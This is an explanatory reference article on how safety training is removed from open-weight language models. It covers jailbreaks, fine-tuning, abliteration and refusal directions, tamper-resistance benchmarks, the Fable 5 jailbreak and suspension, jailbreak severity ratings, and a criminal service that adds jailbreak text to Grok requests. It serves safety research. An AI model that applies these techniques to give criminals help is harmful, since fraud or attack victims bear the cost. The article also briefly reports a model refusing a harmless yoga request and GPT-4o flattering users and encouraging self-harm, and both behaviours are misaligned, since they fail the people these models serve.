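# Unlocking open-weight language models and the risk of criminal instruction manuals

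## Open weights, refusals and the question of a shared unlocking method

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. It contains a very large network of simple processing units, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a news report of May 2026, compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model outputs; the developer does not write the replies, or rules for them, by hand. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

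Developers differ in whether they hand over that copy. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights for anyone to download, run, change and pass on. Many people call these models "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" because most developers keep the training data and training code to themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several advantages of publishing weights: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear, and some safety research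 is impossible without the weights.

Most open-weight models are trained to refuse to help with crimes, but people who have the weights can undo that training. If one person works out how and shares the method, could many people end up with usable instructions for crimes?

### Knowledge first, refusals later

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model predicts the text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights slightly after each error. The text includes chemistry textbooks, court reports and chain letters unless the developer filters them out. A model that learns to predict such texts well also learns much of what they contain, without anyone selecting facts to teach it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,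 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

Models learn to refuse after pre-training, when developers train them further on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning) and reward some kinds of answer over others. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models either to answer a request in full or to decline it outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked for openly malicious requests but less well when people hid their purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method based on the content of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. Training penalises answers that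 break the safety policy, more heavily for severe breaches, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful. A model trained this way may explain a dangerous subject in general terms but withhold the working details.

Because safety training comes after pre-training, it mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, not what it knows. Removing the refusals exposes that knowledge but does not by itself add to it. A model that never learned much chemistry will answer chemistry questions once its refusals are removed, but its answers will be poor. Researchers use the word "compliance" for answering a harmful request instead of refusing it, whether or not the answer is correct, so a model with a high compliance rate may still give many wrong answers.

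Closed models have further protection outside the weights. Their operators filter requests and answers, monitor use and ban accounts. These system-level safeguards depend on users reaching the model through the operator. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but the person running a copy can leave them off, and the developer cannot see this or recall the copy.

### Rewording a request and changing the model

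One of the two ways people get past refusals is a jailbreak, which means wording a request so that a model answers it even though its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same refusals and has to use the jailbreak again. Jailbreaks work on both open and closed models.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), whose toolkit *TamperBench* measures how well models withstand tampering, define tampering as modifying a model's weights or its internal signals, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. Some people tamper by fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance. Others use abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusal without retraining the model. Tampering can also happen by accident, when a business adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals.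 An unlocked model is a copy of an open-weight model whose refusals are largely gone, and it stays that way for everyone who runs it.

Tampering is mainly a problem with open models, but some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the developer's service, and researchers have weakened refusals that way too, as Casper and colleagues note. In that case the customer never receives the altered weights, and the developer can inspect the training examples, monitor how the customer uses the altered model and shut it down.

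### A prompt, a tool or a finished model

"Sharing a method" can mean several things, and they ask very different amounts of the person at the receiving end.

Someone might share a jailbreak prompt, which others can copy without skill. But the prompt works only on some models, and the operator of a closed model who sees it circulating can filter it or train the model against it.

Someone might instead share a removal tool, software that automates the tampering. The user still has to obtain the original weights, run the tool and judge whether the result is any good. NPR reports that such tools have sharply reduced the expertise required. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told the broadcaster that the job once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now takes an internet connection and a laptop that costs about $400. This can only be true of fairly small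 models, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a laptop has, both to modify and to run.

Or someone might share the finished unlocked model, a set of files that others can download and use without knowing how to remove safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, build their account of misuse around this possibility. They sort the people who might exploit an open model into four tiers: ordinary users who change no weights, skilled developers working on a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. They argue that the interaction between tiers matters most. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result, which ordinary users can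 then run directly.

One competent person with a motive to publish is enough to put an unlocked model into circulation, and after that it matters much less how many others could make one. Bengio and colleagues are surely right that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but this is less reassuring than it is often taken to be. Hardware still limits the audience, because someone with a home computer can make little use of an unlocked copy of a very large model unless somebody else hosts it.

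### Five links between a shared method and a crime

Five things must happen in sequence before a shared unlocking method leads to a crime. A different kind of evidence is relevant to each.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | People can strip out most of the refusals | Experiments comparing refusals before and after tampering |
| Passing on | Others can obtain the tool or the unlocked model | Counts of models and downloads; traces on forums |
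| Kept ability | The unlocked model still performs about as well as the original | Tests of general ability, and expert checks of its answers |
| Advantage | Its answers help more than the other sources a person has | Comparisons with those sources; trials with novices |
| Execution | Someone turns the help into a crime | Criminal cases; expert judgement of what the crime demands |

Each step in the argument depends on the ones above it, so the argument fails if any step fails. Even conclusive proof that refusals are easy to remove would not show whether an unlocked model gives criminals an advantage. Much public argument about unlocked models overlooks this, with one side focusing on removing refusals and the other on carrying out the crime.

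There is little dispute that safeguards can be removed. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective form of tampering for each of the 21 open-weight models they tested. People are also clearly sharing models altered in this way. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as lacking safeguards. A label does not prove that a model works, and nobody can tell from a download what it is for. Security researchers have legitimate uses for models that never refuse, and so do police forces that want to simulate an attack.

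Tampering can damage a model's general abilities, which is easy to overlook, so Hossain and colleagues count it as successful only if compliance rises and those abilities largely survive. Their main comparison excludes any result in which the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell by more than a tenth. Without this restriction, some models looked very harmful by the compliance measure but had lost so much ability that they would probably have been little practical help.

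An unlocked copy can do roughly as much as the original model could at most, though a determined group can make it more capable by training it on specialist material. Open-weight models are also improving. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on tests of hacking skill as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

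Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other sources available to them. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, websites and books already allow. Tse and colleagues reason that an open model's marginal risk is minimal if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but they add that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

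The choice of baseline can also determine how risky a release appears. If a moderately dangerous unlocked model is already in circulation, a slightly better release adds only a little risk, and so does the one after it. Bengio and colleagues warn that these steps can compound into a large increase in total risk, even though each looked acceptable at the time. A low marginal risk therefore describes only one release at one moment, and is a poor guide to how much an unlocked model can help a criminal compared with, say, a library.

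The evidence is thinnest on execution, partly because someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with any company. Criminal cases reveal only people who were caught and whose devices the police searched, so a short list of cases is less reassuring than it would be for a closed service with logs.

### A scam letter and an explosive device

The same chain can run differently depending on the crime, as two examples show. The first is a fake bank letter asking the reader to send money.

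Removing refusals matters less for fraudulent letters than one might expect, because their text can be almost identical to that of honest ones. The crime lies in who sends the letter and why, and training a model to refuse based on the user's apparent intent works worst in such cases. An unlocked model is also easy to pass on, since a small model that runs on ordinary hardware can write a competent letter. NPR describes an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user wanted to get around a model's refusals to make scam calls and another recommended a removal tool. Any ability lost in unlocking hardly matters, because a model that has become worse at mathematics can still write fluent prose, and the sender can ask for another letter if one comes out badly.

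Language models help fraudsters by lowering their costs. Fraudsters had templates long before, but models let them produce more messages, with more variety and with good grammar in languages they do not speak. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* makes the same point about extremist propaganda, reporting that generative AI has dramatically cut the cost of persuasive, customised text. Writing the letter is most of the work of carrying out the fraud. Fraudsters also need addresses, a way to send the messages and a way to collect the money, but they already have these. In Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, researchers at two security companies who spent 293 days studying open models running outside the big platforms' controls warned that hackers could take over the computers running them. The hackers could then produce spam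 and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common it is.

Removal matters much more for an explosive device than for the letter, because a plain request for bomb-making instructions is a standard example of what developers train models to refuse. Passing on works the same way in both cases. Kept ability becomes a serious matter, since the instructions have to be correct and a novice has no safe way to check them. A mistake that would only spoil a letter could make the device fail or injure its maker. Only comparison can settle whether the model has an advantage over existing manuals, which are available in print and online and are sometimes wrong. A model can answer follow-up questions, which a manual cannot, but it can also give wrong answers with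 great confidence.

The two crimes differ in what it takes to carry them out. A would-be bomber needs materials, and buying them can attract attention. The work also takes practical skill, a place to do it, and secrecy throughout the preparation. A model can offer advice about these things but cannot supply them. NPR also cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. If true, the claim is evidence about removal and passing on, but it does not show whether the answers were right or whether the person could have acted on them.

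Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference does not clearly count against their using unlocked models, because a free model on a private laptop is cheap, accessible and adaptable. Its reliability is doubtful, which again raises the questions of how much ability a model keeps after unlocking and how much advantage it gives the user.

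Carrying out a bombing is difficult enough that there should be far fewer bombers than fraudsters, with or without a model. Bombs are still no less of a worry, because a single success can do serious damage, while a fraudster needs thousands of letters to do so. The useful evidence on scam letters is therefore about scale and cost, while for bombs it is about whether a model gets even a few people past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them.

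## What a developer can do once an unlocking method is known

When a method for unlocking a closed model becomes public, the developer still controls every copy and can filter requests and answers, monitor use, ban accounts, correct the model or withdraw it. Most of these measures do not affect people who run their own copy of an open-weight model.

| Response | Closed model | Copy that a user runs |
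|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The operator changes the filter for everyone | The user decides whether to run a filter |
| Monitoring | The operator can search its logs | The developer sees nothing |
| Banning accounts | The operator closes the account, though the user may open another | There is no account to close |
| Correcting the model | Every user gets the new version | The old version stays until the user replaces it |
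| Withdrawing the model | The operator switches it off | The copy keeps working |

### From filters to withdrawal

Filtering is often the quickest response. Operators of closed models use classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to a weaker model, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In August the company loosened its separate biology filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology questions then triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. Users did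 not have to install anything to receive either change.

AISI thinks filters are worth publishing with open weights, even though users can leave them off, because the filters prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give businesses something to build on. The filters will stop fewer unsophisticated users once somebody shares an unlocked model without them.

Monitoring lets an operator find abuse that its filters missed. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, a policy that it admits has a real downside for its customer relationships. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model has no such records, so it can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace an incident to a user.

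A correction to an open-weight model works only if people adopt it, as Tse and colleagues note. A hospital or a bank might well install a version with better refusals, but a criminal with a working unlocked copy has no reason to.

Casper and colleagues illustrate withdrawal with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but existing copies would have kept working and their owners could have passed them on.

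A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back after release. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, calls the result potentially catastrophic because people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.

Other companies that host an open-weight model for paying users can still filter content, monitor use and ban users, much as the operator of a closed model does. The sites that distribute weights can remove files or check who downloads them. Tse and colleagues consider these hosts and sites the main remaining points of control, but warn that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Researchers can also mark a model's weights to recognise altered copies, or work out which original a copy came from. Both techniques can help investigators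 after a crime, although a determined person can defeat them.

The developer also has all five responses available until it publishes the weights. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service. Z.AI helped write the framework that cites this release as an example, so the praise is not fully independent. This order is still sensible, because a developer can fix the model against any unlocking method found before the weights are published.

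### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, after the government learned of the Amazon report. (A hacker had also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic disputed that too, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes, but it was a separate matter.)

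The US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the two models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users in order to comply. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. It did not mention a shutdown for Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, also describes the order as covering foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

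The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the administration had heard of the jailbreak from what it called a "highly credible trusted partner", and that it acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. In its statement, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said that the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

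Anthropic's later account is less dismissive, adding that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But by then the company had tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had lost a great deal of business over the claim being tested. If the results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

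On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), 19 days after the public had lost access.

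The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Commerce had never treated a model as a controlled item in this way. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry has relied on for its view that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

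The suspension still worked. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access to a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. A similar order about an open-weight model could stop the developer from distributing it further, but would not affect the copies already on people's computers. It might also face a stronger legal objection. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation, a description that seems to fit published weights better than it fits a model behind a login.

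### Closed models fail too

Keeping the weights private does not prevent jailbreaks. CNAS describes a shift in favour of attackers within a few months. By January 2026 Anthropic had a defence that withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks, about 198,000 attempts, without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. In February AISI developed an automated attack that needs only a model's outward responses, so keeping the weights secret now offers less protection. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. CNAS does not say how many kinds of request that jailbreak covered, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5.

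No developer expects to block every unlocking method. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. Developers can still influence how much work it takes to find a prompt that succeeds, which the proof does not address.

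After one company blocks a shared prompt, the prompt can also still work on another company's model. Researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a prompt that had led ChatGPT to produce sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). In such a case, each operator has to fix its own service.

In August 2026 *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, a report by the security company ThreatDown, described a service that sells "unfiltered" AI to criminals for $12.99 to $99 a month. The sellers implied that they had built their own model, but ThreatDown examined their website's code and found that they were renting Grok from its developer, xAI, and adding jailbreak text to every customer's request. The code also named Claude and two open-weight models, which the sellers reached through another company's hosting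 service.

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) considers the link to Grok well supported, since both the code and the service's own answers pointed to it, and the link to Claude weaker, since only the code did. This gives the answers too much weight. ThreatDown itself warns that the operators of such a service can make it report whatever they like, and the service identified itself as Grok 4 while the code listed versions of Grok 3. The code is better evidence of where the answers come from, but it doesn't show whether they are useful to a criminal. The service claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which, even if true, is about eight messages per user.

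The service's sellers depend on xAI, which can close their account or build a filter for the repeated jailbreak text. Their customers would then have to wait until the sellers found another account or model. ThreatDown reasonably argues that the business as a whole is hard to shut down, because the companies behind its hosting, payments and models each see only part of the operation.

But new accounts can be cheap. Researchers at Okta, a company that makes login software, found more than half a dozen advertisements for illegal access to AI models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one seller offered discounted access to Claude by exploiting the free credit a cloud provider gives to new customers. A seller who works this way can replace a banned account for little money. The same seller could read every prompt its customers sent, which gives anyone planning a crime a reason to prefer a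 model on a private computer.

### Rating a jailbreak

The argument over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. A jailbreak gets the highest score, 4, if it produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts' work, and if misuse would have severe consequences. It scores lower if its output is often wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability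 scores 0.

The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization is the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack. Anthropic counts only skill with language models here, since capability gain already accounts for hacking expertise. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

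Assessors add up the four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, where each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is 0, the level is 0 and they don't score the other axes. They may raise the final level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, disclosed in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because it would have given attackers something new and valuable. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain and severity level are both 0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The rating measures what the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, not how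 harmful the flaw is.

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale. One of them, depth, is missing from Anthropic's draft. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also over a long task that the model carries out on its own. Resilient Cyber makes the related criticism that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates.

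### The same axes for an unlocked model

Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks of models that a company operates. This reference extends it to shared unlocked models and to crimes other than hacking.

Discoverability would get the full score, because anyone can download the file. Breadth would usually be high as well, since people who remove refusals generally try to remove them for every subject at once. Ease of weaponization would be high for a small model, because a user can simply ask it, and lower for a very large one that needs expensive hardware or someone willing to host it. This axis doesn't measure the practical work of a physical crime.

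The remaining factor, capability gain, depends on what the original model could do and on what else is available. An unlocked model that writes scam letters no better than a dozen other models would score 0, and the rating would end there despite the high scores on the other factors. A newly released model could score much higher if it gave reliable help that people could not get from existing models, websites or books.

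The draft allows assessors to raise a level when no fix is likely soon, which is always the case for an unlocked model in circulation. CNAS lists responses to a serious jailbreak that range from correcting the model to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. The developer can do none of these for copies that other people hold. The remaining option on the list is to protect the likely targets, for instance by fixing the software that attackers would go after.

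Ratings would also change differently over time. A developer can make a jailbreak of a closed model useless within weeks by blocking it, but an unlocked model's rating falls only as its capability gain shrinks. That happens when defenders remove the weaknesses the model could exploit or, as with Log4Shell, when other tools catch up.

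## Experiments on removing safety training

Researchers have studied the removal of safety training, the first link in the chain, in much the same way since 2023. They give a model a list of harmful requests and count the refusals, then tamper with the model and repeat the test. Most also test the model's general abilities before and after, to see whether the tampering reduced them.

### Early experiments and their cost

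In 2023 the most capable open-weight model was Meta's Llama 2 70B, named for its size of 70 billion parameters, or weights. Meta had put a lot of work into safety-training the chat version. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports undoing that training for less than $200 by retraining the model on one graphics processor.

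The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the retrained one refused five. Automatic counts of refusals are often wrong, so a person also read every answer the retrained model gave on this list. On a second list, which had 520 requests, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of the time under a simple jailbreak, while the retrained 70B model refused five requests without one. Its scores on two general exams rose by a point each, which is probably noise. Lermen and his co-authors did not release the altered model, the training examples or the exact method.

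That experiment required the weights, but the one in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) did not. The researchers used OpenAI's paid retraining service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on a handful of harmful examples for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. As far as they could tell, OpenAI's checks on customers' training material flagged nothing.

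The same team also retrained the model on a set of everyday instructions, as a business might, and the share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

OpenAI ran the service, though, so it could add safety examples to every customer's training material. Qi and colleagues showed that adding such examples to harmful training material reduced the share of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23.0%.

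Inspecting customers' training material is less effective when the material looks harmless. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes retraining models on specially prepared examples that contain nothing harmful. Safety scores fell by more than 60% on average across the open models tested, and the method also weakened the safety training of three closed models.

By July 2024, removing safety training from open-weight models cost almost nothing. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) removed the refusals of Meta's Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and those of the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The models' scores on general exams barely changed. The $200 budget of the year before is not quite comparable, because it also paid for producing training examples while Volkov reused existing ones, but even $200 is not much of an obstacle to someone planning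 a crime.

Volkov's changes to Llama 3 are also easy to share, because they fit into a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone could add to their own copy of the model. A good unlocked version of the 70B model was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original, so other people did not have to wait for Volkov's file.

Volkov's success rate counts any attempt to answer, whatever its quality. Volkov reports that the altered models' answers looked reasonable to the naked eye, but that is a much weaker test than having a chemist check them.

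### Where refusal sits inside a model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) explained much of why a few minutes of retraining could undo months of safety work, which the earlier experiments had not. While a model runs, it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and a "direction" is one particular pattern of change across that list. Refusal depended on a single direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

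Researchers tested whether the direction associated with refusal actually causes it by suppressing and strengthening that direction. When they suppressed it, the models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. If the direction merely accompanied refusal, strengthening it should not have produced new refusals.

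The finding made abliteration possible. Refusal occupied such a small part of the model's internal activity that an edit could suppress it without using any examples of harmful answers, while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's ability. It finds that each kind has its own direction, although the safety-related ones resemble one another. Pushing a model along any of these directions has much the same effect on how readily it refuses, but removing one leaves other components of refusal in place. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes one of the newer defences, reviews several such studies and concludes that refusal in newer models cannot be reduced to a single direction. It also cites evidence that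 models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

The existence of several refusal directions matters less to a developer than it might seem. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* that it does not prove that removing several of them removes more refusal. A person who wants an unlocked model also does not need a complete account of refusal, because an edit that misses part of the mechanism is good enough if the model stops refusing most requests.

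### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

By 2025 there were dozens of removal studies and dozens of proposed defences, but they were very hard to compare because each team chose its own requests, scoring and kind of tampering. Developers of defences often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but Casper and colleagues found that the best result outsiders had confirmed was several hundred steps.

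TamperBench, the toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, runs the same tests on every model. Its main comparison covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have had little or no training beyond pre-training, and others are chat versions. Five are variants of Llama 3 8B that other researchers trained specifically to resist tampering.

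The team subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering. Six retrain the model on harmful material, and two retrain it on harmless material to imitate accidental tampering. The last leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs. Abliteration isn't among the nine, so evidence about it must come from other studies.

How well tampering works depends a good deal on the set-up, so a single failed attempt could make a vulnerable model look resistant. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, varying the set-up each time. With 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, that makes 7,560 trials. For each pairing, they kept the trial that produced the most harmful model, provided the model passed a test of general ability.

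The test used 560 questions from a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. A tampered model could lose at most 10% of its original score. If it lost more, the trial did not count, however harmful the answers were. A model that scored 50 before tampering had to score at least 45 afterwards, and one that scored 20 had to score at least 18.

When the team looked only for the most harmful answers and ignored the exam, one kind of retraining lowered Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. Raising the allowed loss in exam performance from 10% to 20% gave higher harmfulness scores, with especially large increases for two of the smaller Qwen models. Someone who only wants scam letters might accept such a loss, so the 10% limit probably understates what tampering can achieve for simple crimes.

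The rule may be too generous for difficult crimes, because a broad exam can miss damage to one specialised subject. Hossain and colleagues compared the exam with tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions. When the exam score fell by a tenth or more, each of the other scores fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. This is good evidence that the exam detects widespread damage, but a model that passes could still have lost some of its knowledge of chemistry.

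### What the harmfulness score measures

The team scored harmfulness with an automatic judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is. If someone asks for a fake letter from a bank, for example, a refusal would score about 0, a few vague remarks about how fraudsters operate would score somewhat higher, and a complete and plausible letter would score close to 1.

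This measure is sensible for the letter, since a fraudulent letter works if it convinces a reader. It is much worse for an explosive device, because the judge does not check whether the instructions work. Detailed, confident instructions with a fatal mistake would also score close to 1.

For every one of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74 within the 10% rule. Among ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. These figures are average quality scores, not the percentage of requests a model answered. Tampering does not always account for most of a high final score. Mistral's 7B chat model scored 0.90 after tampering, but it had already scored 0.64 before.

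The most effective kind of tampering, retraining that borrows from jailbreaks, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary retraining on harmful examples averaged 0.81 or 0.82, depending on the version. Because ordinary retraining worked almost as well as the best technique, developers cannot expect much protection from keeping any single technique secret.

Some of the differences between models reflect the quality of their answers more than how often they refuse. After tampering, the chat versions of Llama 3 scored higher than the base versions, most clearly at the smallest size. When the researchers broke the score into its parts, they found that both versions refused about equally often but the chat versions gave better answers. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that safety training made the models easier to corrupt. In the Qwen3 family,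 by contrast, the chat versions refused more often and gave worse answers than the base versions.

The University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, reports the result correctly but overstates the standing of the models tested. They are smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the laboratory behind the study, notes in the announcement that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, and the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo support this.

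### Models trained to resist

The five resistant variants were the most interesting models in the comparison, and the most disappointing. All of them exceeded 0.74 like the rest.

TAR did best. Its developers had simulated tampering during training to teach the model to withstand it, and its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the 0.88 of the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model. But even before any attack, TAR scored only about 18% on the general exam, against about 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. A developer could hardly offer such a model to customers, and TAR may be less harmful partly because it is worse at answering questions in general.

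Another variant, CRL, kept its exam score. Its worst case under hostile tampering was 0.87, practically the same as the ordinary model's. It was more resistant to accidental loss of safety training, averaging 0.26 after retraining on harmless material, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. That is useful to a hospital adapting a model to its own records, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

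Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. On both chat models, four defences left average harmfulness after hostile tampering within 0.04 of the figure for the undefended model. Two others seriously damaged the general ability of the Llama models and still left harmfulness at 0.70 or above.

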